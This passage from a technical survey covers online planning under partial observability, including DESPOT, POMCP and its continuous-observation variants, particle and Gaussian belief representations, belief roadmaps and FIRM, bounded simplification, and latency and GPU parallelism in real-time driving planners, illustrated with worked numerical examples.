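A planner that optimises over a few scenarios can overfit its plan to chance events in them. Ye and colleagues demonstrated this with an explorer who can drive four cells to a treasure worth between 101 and 150. Each move has an even chance of wrecking the vehicle, so the best policy is to stay put. A noisy sensor reports the treasure's value at every step. With two possible values, 500 scenarios were enough for the planner to always stay. With 50 possible values, the scenarios were spread over so many observations that each branch held only a handful. In some branches, few vehicles broke down by chance, so the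 planner drove off about half the time.

DESPOT remedies this by penalising complex policies. It maximises $\hat V_\pi - \lambda|\pi|$, where $\hat V_\pi$ is the average reward of policy $\pi$ over the scenarios, $|\pi|$ is the number of decisions in its tree, and $\lambda$ is a constant the designer tunes in advance. Where a branch has too few scenarios to justify a complicated plan, the planner falls back on the default policy. The penalty raised the explorer's average reward from −6.06 to 0, the best possible. On Pocman, a version of Pac-Man with about 10<sup>56</sup> states and hidden ghosts, it raised the score from 270 to 318.

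The penalty on size also has a theoretical justification. Ye and colleagues proved that on the order of $|\pi|\ln(|\pi||A||\Omega|)$ scenarios are enough to do nearly as well as any given policy $\pi$. If the default at the junction is to take the detour, the policy that goes after two "clear" readings has only three decisions: look, look, go. The number of observations, $|\Omega|$, enters through a logarithm, so for a three-decision policy and 9 actions, going from 100 observations to a million little more than doubles the number of scenarios needed. If every good policy is large, the number of scenarios may have to grow exponentially.

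With one second per step, DESPOT did better than POMCP on all seven problems that Ye and colleagues tested. On Tag, DESPOT averaged −6.23, close to the −6.03 of the offline solver SARSOP, while POMCP averaged −7.14. The gap between DESPOT and POMCP was much wider on Laser Tag (−8.45 versus −19.58), where the robot must also locate itself with a noisy range finder.

Much of that last gap comes from the default policies. When Sunberg and Kochenderfer (2017) gave POMCP better rollouts on Laser Tag in *Online algorithms for POMDPs with continuous state, action, and observation spaces*, it scored −14.1, while QMDP scored −10.5 without any search. The best default policy also doesn't always lead to the best search. Of the defaults that Ye and colleagues tried for DESPOT on Laser Tag, one of the worst on its own, at −19.8, gave the best final result, while one that scored −10.0 on its own improved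 only to −9.8 with search.

### Keeping the tree from the last step

After the system acts and receives an observation, the part of the tree below that action and observation is still a valid search from the new belief, so POMCP keeps it and discards the rest. The saving depends on how many observations are possible. If the vehicle at the junction looks and observes "clear", POMCP keeps about 71% of the simulations in which the vehicle looked. With 100 equally likely observations, it would keep about 1%.

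The part of the search tree that a planner keeps is valid only if the model has not changed. Kurniawati and Yadav designed the adaptive belief tree (ABT) for when the model does change, such as when a robot finds a new obstacle. ABT stores its simulated histories, finds those that the change affects, and repairs them instead of planning from scratch. This helps most when the change is local. If fog degrades every sensor reading, it affects nearly every history, and ABT can reuse little.

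### Why continuous observations break the search

POMCP's tree grows deeper only when simulations return to the same node, which requires an observation to repeat. If the sensor returns a real number, such as a distance, the chance of a repeat is zero. Every simulation then starts a new branch, and the tree never grows past its first layer of observations.

The obvious fix is to limit the number of branches. Progressive widening allows a node at most $kN^{\alpha}$ branches after $N$ visits. With $k = 5$ and $\alpha = 1/3$, a node has at most 50 branches after 1,000 visits, so each branch gets about 20 visits on average. While a node is at its limit, new simulations follow existing branches. Double progressive widening also limits the number of actions in the same way, so a planner can handle continuous steering or acceleration.

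The tree now grows deeper, but each branch still contains only one particle, the state that produced its observation, so the search below it treats that state as known. Sunberg and Kochenderfer proved that a slightly modified version of POMCP with double widening converges to the QMDP values, so more computing time only brings it closer to the wrong answer. They attribute similar failures in DESPOT to the same mechanism and expect it in ABT.

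Suppose looking at the junction returns a signal strength instead of "clear" or "occupied". The search then treats every simulated signal as if it identified the state perfectly. Looking therefore scores 7 however noisy the sensor is, as it does under QMDP, and a vehicle with a useless sensor would look forever.

### POMCPOW and PFT-DPW

Sunberg and Kochenderfer proposed two planners that put several particles in each branch and weight them by how likely the branch's observation is in each. In POMCPOW (POMCP with observation widening), a simulation that goes down an existing branch adds its own new state there, with weight $O(o \mid s', a)$, the probability or density of that branch's observation in that state. The search then draws a state from this weighted collection and continues from it. If a branch for a "clear" reading has received four clear states and one occupied one, their total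 weights are 4 × 0.85 = 3.4 and 0.15, so the occupied state correctly gets a probability of 0.15/3.55, or 4.2%. The more often the search visits a branch, the more particles the branch collects and the more detailed its belief becomes.

PFT-DPW (particle filter trees with double progressive widening) simulates whole beliefs. Each node holds a fixed number of weighted particles, and adding a branch means updating all of them. This makes every step slower, but the belief is usable as soon as the node exists. The planner can also use rewards that depend on the belief itself, such as a reward for reducing uncertainty. In the algorithm's original tests, twenty particles per node were enough for good results on every problem.

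In the first of these problems, Light Dark, an agent on a line must stop at position 0, but its position sensor is accurate only near position 10, so it should go there first. In Sub Hunt, a submarine can use active sonar to find its target at any range, but this alerts the target and lowers the chance of a hit. In the third, a car must make three lane changes among drivers whose habits it doesn't know.

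| Planner | Light Dark | Sub Hunt | Lane changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| QMDP | −6.4 | 28.0 | not run |
| POMCP with double widening | −7.3 | 28.3 | 29.6 |
| DESPOT | −6.8 | 26.8 | 36.0 |
| POMCP, observations sorted into bins | 61.1 | 28.0 | not run |
| DESPOT, observations sorted into bins | 54.2 | 27.4 | not run |
| POMCPOW | 56.1 | 69.2 | 30.9 |
| PFT-DPW | 57.2 | 77.4 | 21.4 |

The unweighted planners score almost the same as QMDP on the first two problems, as the theory predicts. Binning the observations solves Light Dark, where each observation is a single sensor reading. It does not help in Sub Hunt, where each observation has eight sonar ranges, so ten bins per range would give 10<sup>8</sup> combinations.

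In the lane-change results, by contrast, DESPOT's deeper search helped more than accurate beliefs did. The car learns about other drivers just by driving near them, so it does not need to seek information. A designer who expects information to arrive anyway may therefore do better without the repair.

Both new planners also need a formula for the observation probabilities, whereas POMCP and DESPOT can search with only a simulator. Sunberg and Kochenderfer argue that ordinary particle filters need the same formula and that an approximate one may be enough. *Voronoi Progressive Widening* (2020) presents a later planner for continuous actions that chooses new actions more cleverly than widening does, and it did better than POMCPOW in several simulated tests.

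### What the particle guarantee requires

Lim, Becker and colleagues (2022), in *Optimality Guarantees for Particle Belief Approximation of POMDPs*, asked how far a plan can go wrong because its beliefs consist of finitely many particles. They define a particle-belief MDP, whose states are sets of $C$ weighted particles. Any sampling-based MDP planner can run on it, at roughly $C$ times the usual simulation effort per step. They proved that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the best value of each action in this MDP is within $2\lambda/(1-\gamma)$ of its true value in the POMDP if

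$$C = \max\left\{\left(\frac{4V_{\max}d_\infty}{\lambda}\right)^2,\ \frac{64V_{\max}^2}{\lambda^2}\left(D\ln\frac{24|A|^{\frac{D+1}{D}}V_{\max}^2D}{\lambda^2}+\ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right)\right\}$$

Here $D$ is the horizon and $V_{\max}$ is the largest reward per step divided by $1-\gamma$. The numbers of states and observations do not appear, so the result covers continuous sensors. They affect it through $d_\infty$, which limits how much more probable a sequence of observations can be under one particular course of events than on average. At the junction this ratio never exceeds 5, because "occupied" has a prior probability of one in five.

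A precise sensor makes $d_\infty$ large. Suppose an object is somewhere on a ten-metre stretch and a sensor locates it with a standard error of one centimetre. After a single reading, $d_\infty$ is about 400, and hardly any of the particles drawn beforehand lie close to the place the sensor indicates.

For a problem with 9 actions, a horizon of 4 steps, rewards of at most 1 per step and a discount factor of 0.95, $V_{\max}$ is 20. Even without such a sensor, the formula then requires 3.5 billion particles to get within 1 of the true value with 95% probability, and the precise sensor raises this to 1.6 trillion. Lim and colleagues used between 23 and 444 particles in their experiments.

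Those small numbers worked well. With the number of simulations held constant, performance on Light Dark and Sub Hunt stopped improving at fewer than ten particles, although on three other problems it kept rising with more particles. The number given by the theorem is always enough, but most problems evidently need far fewer. The theorem's guarantee doesn't cover 444 particles, so the evidence that a few hundred suffice comes only from the tests.

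The extension from single decisions to a whole run also requires the system to update its real belief exactly between decisions. A robot that tracks its belief with particles does not do this.

### When the particles run out

The simplest particle filter moves every particle forward with the simulator and keeps those whose simulated observation matches the real one. With 100 equally likely observations, about 10 of 1,000 particles remain after one step, and probably none after two. The filter can run more simulations until it has enough matches, but with a continuous sensor no simulated observation matches exactly. Silver and Veness replenished the particles with a heuristic known as particle reinvigoration.

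A weighted filter keeps all the particles and multiplies each weight by the probability of the observation. After a while a few particles have nearly all the weight, so the filter resamples by drawing a new set in proportion to the weights. This duplicates heavy particles and drops light ones.

Resampling can delete a possibility that matters. Suppose the vehicle at the junction has 20 particles, 4 of them "occupied". After one "clear" reading, these 4 have 4.2% of the total weight. If the filter then draws 20 new particles, there is a 42% chance that none of them is "occupied". The junction doesn't change while the vehicle waits, so no later reading can bring the lost state back. The planner then treats the junction as certainly clear and goes, even though there is a one in 24 chance that it is occupied. With 1,000 particles this would practically never happen, but smaller risks would still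 be easy to lose, which matters when the planner has to keep the probability of failure below a limit.

Many filters resample only when the effective sample size, $1/\sum_i w_i^2$ for normalised weights $w_i$, falls below a threshold. In this example the effective sample size is still 17.3 out of 20, so such a filter would keep all its particles and keep tracking the correct probabilities.

More hidden facts make the problem much worse. Suppose a robot tracks independent yes-or-no facts, each at even odds, and receives one 85% accurate reading of each. Every fact multiplies the effective sample size by 0.67. With 10 facts, 1,000 particles are equivalent to about 19, and with 20 facts the filter needs roughly 2,900 particles for each effective one. Lee, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Rao-Blackwellized Online Planning for High-Dimensional POMDPs*, explain that this also makes the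 value estimates in the search tree erratic, so the planner needs more simulations as well as more particles. They use particles only for the part of the state that has no convenient formula. In a simulated search for victims in a building, the particles represent the robot's position, and each particle has formulas for the map and for the chance of a victim behind each door. With the same computing budget, this planner earned more reward than purely particle-based ones while using far fewer particles.

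### What happens when the search stops early?

These planners are anytime algorithms: they can return an action whenever time runs out. The quality of that action depends on the planner. If DESPOT's upper and lower bounds at the root differ by $\epsilon$ when it stops, the value of its policy, minus a penalty for policy size, is within $\epsilon$ of the best achievable in the full scenario tree. An upper bound that is too low by up to $\delta$ adds at most $\delta$ to that gap.

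At the junction, before any search, the default detour gives a lower bound of 0, and the expected value for a vehicle that knew the state gives an upper bound of 8. If the planner stops there, the vehicle takes the detour and loses at most 8, the gap between the bounds. Its actual loss is 4.47. This guarantee covers only the sampled scenarios, so the gap can close completely even when those scenarios misrepresent the real risks. In that case, only the separate result on the number of scenarios limits the loss.

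POMCP has no comparable bound on its error when it stops after a few hundred simulations, although its running averages converge in the limit. If each simulated step takes a millisecond, the planner can run 25 four-step simulations in a tenth of a second, an average of fewer than three for each of 9 actions. With so few, the choice depends mostly on the rollouts. At the junction, random rollouts favour the detour, while estimates from QMDP favour waiting.

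More planning time usually helps, but not always. Lim and colleagues found that POMCPOW did worse on Light Dark when its time limit rose from 0.03 to 0.1 seconds. They suspect that beliefs with a single particle made it overconfident in a poor plan. AdaOPS, a planner that merges similar observations, also did worse with more time in one version of a pursuit problem. With very little time on that problem, the planners that update whole sets of particles did far worse than the others, because trying 20 actions with a slow simulator kept their trees shallow. But on Sub Hunt, the same planners were close to their best after 0.01 seconds because of QMDP rollouts.

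Searching deeper also has risks. Tan and Xu show that for a fixed number of simulations, their bound on the error first falls and then rises with depth. A deeper search depends less on the crude estimates at its leaves, but it spreads the same simulations over more branches. Their analysis doesn't cover POMCP's rule for choosing actions, because that rule depends on the results of earlier simulations.

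Depth also limits all these planners. *Think Fast and Far* (Liang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that online planners that try every action at every belief tend to do poorly when they have to look more than 15 steps ahead. With 9 actions and 64 scenarios, the fifteenth level of a full DESPOT has up to 1.3 × 10<sup>16</sup> nodes. Sampling reduces the number of observations considered, but the number of action sequences still grows exponentially, which is why long-horizon planners use macro-actions.

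## Can the belief be described more simply?

A particle planner describes its belief with a list of sampled states, and the list has to be long when many facts are uncertain. If the belief has a regular shape, a few numbers can describe it instead. The planner can then predict how those numbers will change as the system moves and senses, so it still takes future observations into account.

### Gaussian beliefs

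The usual choice of shape is the Gaussian, or bell curve. Its mean $\mu$ gives the best estimate of each state variable, and its covariance matrix $\Sigma$ gives the variance of each estimate (its average squared error) and how errors in different variables are correlated. Together they contain $d(d+3)/2$ distinct numbers for $d$ variables, so a robot's position and heading need 9, and an arm with eight joint angles and eight joint speeds needs 152. A table with ten cells per variable would need 1,000 entries for the robot and 10<sup>16</sup> for the arm.

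A Kalman filter updates the two parts. For an action $a$ it first predicts

$$\bar\mu = f(\mu,a), \qquad \bar\Sigma = F\Sigma F^\top + M$$

and then corrects the prediction with the observation $o$:

$$K = \bar\Sigma C^\top (C\bar\Sigma C^\top + N)^{-1}, \qquad \mu' = \bar\mu + K\,(o - h(\bar\mu)), \qquad \Sigma' = (I-KC)\,\bar\Sigma$$

Here $f$ is the motion model, and $h$ gives the reading a noiseless sensor would return. $F$ and $C$ are their slopes at the current estimate, and $M$ and $N$ are the covariances of the motion noise and the sensor noise. With ordinary matrix methods, the time per update grows roughly with the cube of the number of variables. The formulas are exact if $f$ and $h$ are linear and the noise is Gaussian. Otherwise, the extended Kalman filter applies them to straight-line approximations of $f$ and $h$.

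The observation $o$ appears only in the formula for the mean, so the planner can work out how uncertain the system will be at the end of a given path before taking any readings.

### Assuming that the most likely observation will arrive

To plan the mean as well, the planner has to assume something about $o$. *Belief space planning assuming maximum likelihood observations* (Platt, Tedrake and colleagues, 2010) assumes that every future observation will be the most likely one, $h(\bar\mu)$. The correction to the mean is then zero, and each sequence of actions leads to exactly one sequence of beliefs. Planning becomes ordinary trajectory optimisation in a space whose coordinates are the entries of $\mu$ and $\Sigma$.

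The optimiser divides the path into segments and adjusts the belief and the action at the start of each. It penalises effort and the covariance at the end of the path, and it requires each segment to finish where the next one begins. While the robot moves, the filter uses the real observations, and the robot replans whenever the filter's mean strays too far from the planned mean.

In one simulated test, a robot moving in a two-dimensional plane has to reach the origin, but its position sensor works well only in the light, near $x = 5$. The sensor's error variance is $\tfrac12(5-x)^2$. The robot's position estimate starts with a variance of 5, which one reading would reduce to 3.6 at the origin but to 0.45 at $x = 4$. The planned path therefore leads away from the goal, stays in the light for a while and then returns. The robot started at (2.5, 0) with an estimated position of (2, 2), and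 it corrected the estimate as it moved into the light.

In the other test, a robot hand locates a puck with a laser that measures distance along a single line. The optimiser produced a scanning motion that nobody had programmed, with short jumps up and down in front of the puck. Each reading is a single number and can reduce the uncertainty in only one direction, so the plan alternates between directions.

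This clearly improves on open-loop planning, which ignores future observations. At the blind junction, the most likely first reading is "clear", and a planner that assumes every reading will be the most likely one plans to look twice and then go, with a predicted value of 7.15. The vehicle replans after each real reading. It goes once "clear" readings outnumber "occupied" ones by two, and it takes the detour as soon as "occupied" readings lead by one, because the most likely next reading is then another "occupied". This policy's actual value is 4.15, compared with 4.47 for the best policy, and its chance of a collision is 0.52%.

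The assumption does more harm when the sensor is poor. With a sensor that is right 65% of the time, the planner assumes it will get five "clear" readings in a row, which has a 9% chance of happening. The vehicle then looks about 12 times on average and its policy is worth −5.9, whereas taking the detour immediately is worth 0. Platt and colleagues compare their own method to planners that treat the world as deterministic and replan after surprises. Such planners cannot hedge against an unlikely but terrible outcome. Platt and colleagues also prove that the robot reaches its goal after finitely many replans, but the proof requires exact motion, bounded observations and an optimiser that always finds a path.

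A designer can use Gaussian beliefs without making this assumption. Brooks also planned over beliefs described by a few parameters, but used random sampling to estimate the range of beliefs that might follow each action. This made the plans more accurate.

### The belief roadmap

A trajectory optimiser improves a first guess and stops at the best path nearby. Agha-mohammadi, Agarwal and colleagues (2015) point out in *SLAP* that finding a good first guess can be as hard as the original problem. If a robot can pass each of ten obstacles on either side, there may be up to 1,024 kinds of route, and bending a route never changes its kind.

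Roadmap planners handle this by searching a graph. The standard version, for a robot that knows its position, samples random positions, keeps those free of obstacles, and joins near neighbours with straight lines. *The Belief Roadmap* (Prentice and Roy, 2009) extends this to Gaussian beliefs. It samples only the means, because a covariance sampled at random has practically no chance of being one the robot can reach. It then predicts the covariance along each edge by assuming that the most likely observations arrive.

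An edge may contain many filter steps, and the covariance formula is not linear, so a simple search repeats all of these steps for every covariance with which the robot might enter the edge. Prentice and Roy avoided the repetition by writing the covariance as $\Sigma = XY^{-1}$, since $X$ and $Y$ do change linearly. In one dimension, for a robot whose position carries over from step to step, the update is

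$$\begin{bmatrix} X' \\ Y' \end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & M \\ 1/N & 1+M/N \end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix} X \\ Y \end{bmatrix}$$

If both noise variances are 1, multiplying ten of these matrices together gives a matrix with rows (4181, 6765) and (6765, 10946). A robot that enters the edge with a variance of 4 starts with $X = 4$ and $Y = 1$, and leaves with a variance of 23,489 / 38,006, or 0.618. The planner computes the combined matrix once and can reuse it for any starting variance.

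This made the search more than 100 times faster and left the predicted covariances unchanged in simulated areas up to 100 metres across, with radio beacons for positioning. The routes passed close to beacons. When the beacons had a short range, the robot reached the goal with a much smaller position error than on the shortest path, and the difference vanished as the range grew. On a map of the MIT campus, the planner found a slightly longer route that kept the robot well localised throughout.

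Prentice and Roy describe their search as linear in the size of the graph and its result as the best path on the roadmap. This depends on keeping only the path with the smaller total variance when two paths reach the same node. That rule is safe in one dimension, but in two it can discard the better path. Suppose one path leaves variances of 4 and 0.1 in the two directions, and another leaves 1 and 2. The search keeps the second because its total is 3, compared with 4.1 for the first. If the next edge passes a beacon that measures the first direction with an error variance of 0.1, the totals become 0.2 for the discarded path and 2.1 for the one it kept.

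### FIRM

Without the shortcut, the search has to treat every path to a node separately, because each may produce a different covariance there. Aghamohammadi (2014), in *Feedback-Based Information Roadmap (FIRM)*, gives the computational complexity of this search as order $nk^n$ for $n$ nodes with $k$ neighbours each. FIRM removes the dependence on the path by making the robot arrive at each node with the same belief every time.

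The roadmap example shows why this is possible. If the robot starts with a variance of 100 instead of 4, its variance after ten steps is still 0.618. As a filter keeps receiving readings of the same quality, its initial uncertainty has less and less effect on its current uncertainty. FIRM therefore defines each node as a belief, consisting of a position and the covariance at which the filter settles there. Each edge is a feedback controller that drives the robot to the next node and holds it there until its belief is close enough to the node's.

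The edges are then independent, so the designer can analyse each one separately before the robot runs. Aghamohammadi simulated every controller with 50 to 100 particles to estimate its penalty and its chance of collision. The simulations use random observations, so FIRM does not need the most-likely-observation assumption. The result is an MDP whose states are the nodes, and ordinary dynamic programming solves it. A graph of $n$ nodes with $k$ neighbours each has $nk$ edges, so construction time is linear in the size of the graph. For a simulated area of about 10,000 square metres, with 500 nodes and three neighbours each, a laptop-class processor built the graph in about three minutes or less. The method also planned for the eight-joint arm, which took the longer of two passages because its sensors worked better there.

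Replanning also takes little computation. If something pushes the robot off its path, the planner connects the new belief to a few nearby nodes, whose values it already has. In an office test, a small wheeled robot found the back door closed, added the door to its map and went round through the front.

FIRM is somewhat inefficient because the robot must wait at every node for its belief to settle, even in the middle of an empty hall. Agha-mohammadi and colleagues changed the method to let the robot decide during the run whether to wait at a node or drive on. It tends to drive on in open space and wait before a narrow passage. They prove that, if the surroundings do not change, the robot succeeds at least as often as with plain FIRM.

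FIRM also needs a controller that can hold the machine at a node, and ordinary linear controllers cannot do this for a wheeled robot that cannot move sideways. Aghamohammadi built special controllers for such robots. If a machine cannot stop, the nodes lie on closed loops that it follows repeatedly.

### Where a single Gaussian fails

All these roadmaps assume that the belief has one peak. Suppose a robot is equally likely to be in either of two identical corridors 20 metres apart, and its position within each is known to about half a metre. The Gaussian with the same mean and variance peaks inside the building, midway between the corridors, and has a standard deviation of 10 metres. The robot is 95% likely to be within a metre of one of the two expected positions, but this Gaussian puts that probability at only about 10%.

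A Kalman filter that starts in one corridor makes the opposite mistake, giving a small covariance around a position that is wrong half the time. The planner then assigns almost no value to reading a door number, the one observation that would show which corridor the robot is in. Aghamohammadi's robot has a safeguard outside the planner for a related case, in which someone carries the robot somewhere else. When the readings differ too much from the predictions, the robot leaves its plan and gathers information first.

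The Kalman filter handles a yes-or-no fact even less well. If 0 means the junction is clear and 1 means it is occupied, the belief starts with a mean of 0.2 and a variance of 0.16. After one "clear" reading, the filter gives a mean of 0.042, which happens to be right. But it gives a variance of 0.099 whichever reading arrives, when the correct variance is 0.040 after "clear" and 0.243 after "occupied". After a second "clear" reading, the mean is −0.028, which implies a negative probability of a car.

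### Mixtures and Rao-Blackwellised search

A belief split between two corridors can be described with two Gaussians, each with a weight. The filter updates both and shifts the weight towards the one that predicts the readings better. This works well when there are few possibilities, but their number multiplies with each ambiguous reading. If each reading could have come from any of three similar doors, ten readings give 3<sup>10</sup> = 59,049 Gaussians, and a planner that looks ahead also has to account for ambiguous future readings. Unknown object types have the same effect. Ten objects that could each belong to any of five classes give almost 10 million combinations.

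Another approach uses a simple description of the belief for planning and a detailed one for tracking. Platt, Kaelbling and colleagues warn in *Efficient planning in non-Gaussian belief spaces and its application to robot grasping* that assuming the belief is Gaussian can lead to large errors. Their planner takes a small sample of possible states and looks for actions whose observations would tell them apart, while a separate filter tracks the full belief. If the sample omits a possibility that matters, the planner will not test for it.

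Rao-Blackwellised planning, which Lee and colleagues used in their search-and-rescue task, represents the belief with a combination of particles and formulas. If a robot might be in either of two corridors, the belief has particles in both. The method is named after a theorem that replacing a random draw with a calculated average never makes an estimate noisier.

With 50 of these particles, the new filter's accuracy was near-optimal, and with 10 it was more accurate than an ordinary particle filter with 10,000. The new planner also built a smaller search tree, earning about as much reward with 100 simulations per decision as the ordinary planner, POMCPOW, did with 1,500. Most of that gain came from using the formulas inside the search. A version that kept the better filter but drew random values from it while planning needed 500 simulations to do slightly better than the full method did with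 100.

Each particle takes longer to update because it has a Kalman filter for every landmark. When the planner simulates futures, it updates those filters with the average predicted observation, which is close to the most-likely-observation assumption for that part of the state. The method also depends on having suitable formulas. Many robots store their maps as grids of cells that are either free or blocked, and a laser reading depends on every cell along the beam. For a beam that crosses 20 cells, an exact average covers 2<sup>20</sup>, or about a million, combinations. Drawing each cell at random avoids the sum but produces checkerboard maps that don't resemble real buildings.

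### Simplifying only as far as the decision allows

None of these methods measures how much a simpler belief has lowered the value of the plan. Vadim Indelman's group at the Technion in Israel works on simplifications that do. *Towards Scalable Online Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Partially Observable Environments* (Indelman, 2025) sets out the group's approach, which relies on the fact that a planner only has to identify the best action. The planner computes lower and upper bounds on each action's value under the full model, using bounds that take little computation. If one action's lower bound is above the upper bounds of all the others, that action is also the best one in the full problem, and the planner can stop. If the bounds overlap, it adds detail and tries again.

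Suppose the vehicle at the junction has many hypotheses about what may be coming and drops the least likely ones, which have a total probability of 1%. Of the remaining probability, 80% is on the junction being clear and 19% on it being occupied, which contributes 8 − 19 = −11 to the value of going. The dropped hypotheses can add at most 0.1 and subtract at most 1, so going is worth between −12 and −10.9. The detour is worth 0, so the vehicle can rule out going without examining the dropped hypotheses. If the split were 90.5% clear and 8.5% occupied, going would be worth between −0.45 and 0.65. That range includes 0, so the vehicle would have to bring the dropped hypotheses back.

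The group has applied this to several parts of the problem. Zhitnikov, Sztyglic and Indelman (2024) use fewer particles to bound a reward for reducing uncertainty. Indelman reports typical speed-ups of 20% to 50%, with the same performance, in simulated navigation among beacons. Lev-Yehudi, Barenboim and Indelman (2024) replace a large learned observation model with one that needs less computation, such as a shallower neural network, and bound the resulting change in value with high probability. Yotam and Indelman (2024) split a large observation, such as a camera image, into parts and use the parts to bound the value. They tested this on a real robot that used a camera to build a map and choose where to go next.

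For problems with finitely many states and observations, Barenboim and Indelman (2026) derive bounds that hold with certainty. These bounds relate the part of the tree that the planner has built to the full problem, whereas DESPOT's bounds cover only the sampled scenarios. The planner can use them to discard actions and to confirm that it has found the best one, often before the tree is complete.

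A 50% speed-up helps a robot, but it does little against exponential growth. When each further step multiplies the work by 900, a planner that runs 1.5 times as fast can look only about 6% of a step further ahead in the same time. When two actions have nearly equal values, the bounds may overlap until the planner has restored every detail, in which case it does the simplified calculation as well as the full one. These bounds, like those of offline solvers, also depend on the original model being right. Shazman and colleagues (2026), from the same group, have started to address this with a planner that prepares for the worst model in a given set.

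### Reusing earlier planning sessions

With continuous observations, POMCP cannot keep any branch of its search tree after a decision, because the real observation never matches a simulated one. Indelman's group still reuses the old simulations by reweighting them to fit the new belief.

Suppose the vehicle at the junction simulated going 100 times from its first belief, with 80 clear and 20 occupied starting states. It then looks and gets the reading "clear", which lowers the probability of "occupied" from 20% to 4.2%. Each old simulation with an occupied junction now counts 4.2 / 20 = 0.21 times, and each one with a clear junction counts 95.8 / 80 = 1.2 times. Without any new simulations, the weighted average reward is 5.35, the correct value of going from the new belief. This technique is called importance sampling, and a variant combines simulations from several earlier sessions. Novitsky,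 Barenboim and Indelman (2025) built it into PFT-DPW, the planner that simulates whole sets of particles.

Reuse works best when the belief has changed little, or has narrowed to something the old simulations covered well. If the first reading is "occupied", each of the 20 occupied simulations gets a weight of 2.9, so the estimate depends mostly on a fifth of the sample and is noisier. If a pedestrian appears who was not in any earlier simulation, the planner has no simulations to reweight and must start over.

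## Can faster hardware and learning meet real-time deadlines?

A vehicle keeps moving while its planner runs. At 15 metres per second it covers 1.5 metres in a 100-millisecond planning cycle and 7.5 metres in half a second. Weng and Yun (2026), in *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network…*, write the stopping distance as

$$d_{\text{stop}} = \frac{v^2}{2a_{\max}} + vL$$

where $v$ is the speed, $a_{\max}$ is the hardest possible braking and $L$ is the latency, the delay between sensing and acting. Suppose the vehicle can brake at 8 metres per second squared. From 15 metres per second, braking alone takes 14.1 metres. The total is 15.6 metres with a delay of 0.1 seconds and 21.6 metres with a delay of 0.5 seconds. If a pedestrian steps out 20 metres ahead, the vehicle with the faster planner stops 4.4 metres short. The other vehicle hits the pedestrian at about 5 metres per second,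 even if its plans are better in every other respect. To stop within 15.6 metres it would have to drive at 12.3 metres per second.

### What late plans do in tests

Gog, Kalra and colleagues (2021) simulated such an emergency in *Pylot*. A person walks out from behind a truck 20 metres ahead of a car travelling at 16 to 22 metres per second, and the car has to swerve. The researchers tested three ordinary path planners, each on a fast, coarse setting and a slow, fine one, with perfect information about the scene. In 99% of cases, one planner finished within 25 milliseconds on its fast setting and within 760 on its slow one. The faster settings did better, and only three of the six combinations of planner and setting avoided a collision at 16 metres per second.

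Weng and Yun added delays to a neural network that drives a simulated car from camera images. With delays of up to 100 milliseconds, the car finished at least 92% of its routes and collided on at most 25%. Collisions rose sharply at 150 milliseconds, and at 200 the car collided on 83% to 100% of routes. Each figure comes from only 12 runs, and the car also received commands less often at longer delays, so the threshold of about 150 milliseconds may be specific to this network and test.

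Many current driving systems are slower than that. *CoSafe* (2026) measured seven of them, which averaged between 169 milliseconds and 4.8 seconds per time step. *Triage Before Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports 63 to 85 milliseconds for traditional software stacks and 0.49 to 4.1 seconds for large learned driving models. At 15 metres per second, a car travels 7 to 62 metres during the learned models' delays. When the test enforced a 500-millisecond deadline and repeated the last command whenever a plan was late, one of these models collided on 80% to 90% of routes. Another took about a second per plan, so it missed every deadline and never left the start.

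Averages can also hide the worst delays. *COLA* (2023) found that planning in a self-driving stack takes longer when there are more obstacles or when the planner looks further ahead. Plans are therefore most likely to be late on crowded streets, where a late plan is most dangerous.

Online belief-space planners such as POMCP and DESPOT are anytime algorithms, so they can return an action whenever they are stopped, but a tight deadline still means a smaller search tree and a worse plan. Engineers can start the planner earlier to give it more time, use parallel hardware to search more in the same time, or do some of the computation before the vehicle runs.

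### Planning the next action during the current one

If each action lasts a tenth of a second, the planner can use that time to prepare the next one. It uses the transition function to predict the belief at the end of the current action, and plans from there. It doesn't yet have the observation that will arrive at that point, which it can handle in two ways.

The planner can choose the next action without the latest observation, so that every decision uses information one step old. At the blind junction, the best policy stops looking when one kind of reading outnumbers the other by two. With this delay, the vehicle has already begun another look by the time the planner processes the decisive reading. Each crossing or detour therefore requires one extra look, and the policy's value drops from 4.47 to 3.47.

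Alternatively, the planner can prepare a separate action for each observation that might arrive. *Online Planning Algorithms for POMDPs* (2014) describes the usual method, which is to keep the part of the search tree that matches the observation received, as POMCP does. At the junction, the planner needs two plans and loses nothing. With 100 possible observations, it must divide its time among 100 plans, and with a continuous sensor there is no matching branch to keep.

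Planning further ahead can compensate for longer delays. *Steins;Gate Drive* (2026) uses a large language model to choose among forecast futures while the car carries out earlier choices. Control lagged by 3.07 seconds with a one-step forecast, but with a twelve-step forecast each set of choices lasted long enough to leave 7.79 seconds to spare. There were no collisions at any setting, but the average speed fell from 73 to 50 kilometres per hour because the car drove more cautiously when its information was old.

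Predicting ahead also depends heavily on the model's accuracy. *At Human Speed* (2018) trained an agent to play a fighting video game with delayed actions. It warns that prediction errors compound and that a search tends to exploit flaws in the model. Adding prediction to a finished system can fail completely. *Triage Before Fine-Tuning* tried three wrappers that let a slow driving model plan in the background. Two failed before completing a route, and with the third the car covered 7% of the route length and collided every time.

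### Why tree search is hard to run in parallel

A graphics processor (GPU) can run thousands of simple calculations at once, but the simulations in a tree search are hard to run in parallel because they depend on each other. POMCP chooses each action using the averages and visit counts from earlier simulations. If 1,000 simulations start together, they all use the same numbers and follow the same path, so most of the work is wasted. Waiting for each simulation to update the tree before starting the next avoids this, but then they run one at a time.

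Processors can avoid waiting for each other by building 1,000 separate trees and combining them at the end, but they then mostly repeat each other's work near the root. Sharing one tree requires coordination, which limits the speedup. If a tenth of the work has to happen in sequence, no number of processors can make the search more than ten times as fast.

GPUs also work best on regular computations. A read from memory can take hundreds of clock cycles, and threads run in groups of 32 that execute the same instruction at the same time, so many threads are idle when they follow tree branches of different lengths.

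### HyP-DESPOT

*HyP-DESPOT* (Cai, Luo and colleagues, 2018) divides the work of the DESPOT planner between the CPU and the GPU. Several CPU threads search one shared tree, each along its own path. When a thread reaches a leaf of the tree, the GPU simulates every action in every sampled scenario there in parallel. The GPU can also split a single simulated step into parts, for example by simulating each pedestrian's movement in a separate group of threads.

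The threads must not all follow the same path. HyP-DESPOT adds a bonus, similar to POMCP's, to actions that few threads have tried. For observations, it uses a virtual loss, which lowers a branch's priority while a thread is working there, so the next thread tends to choose another branch.

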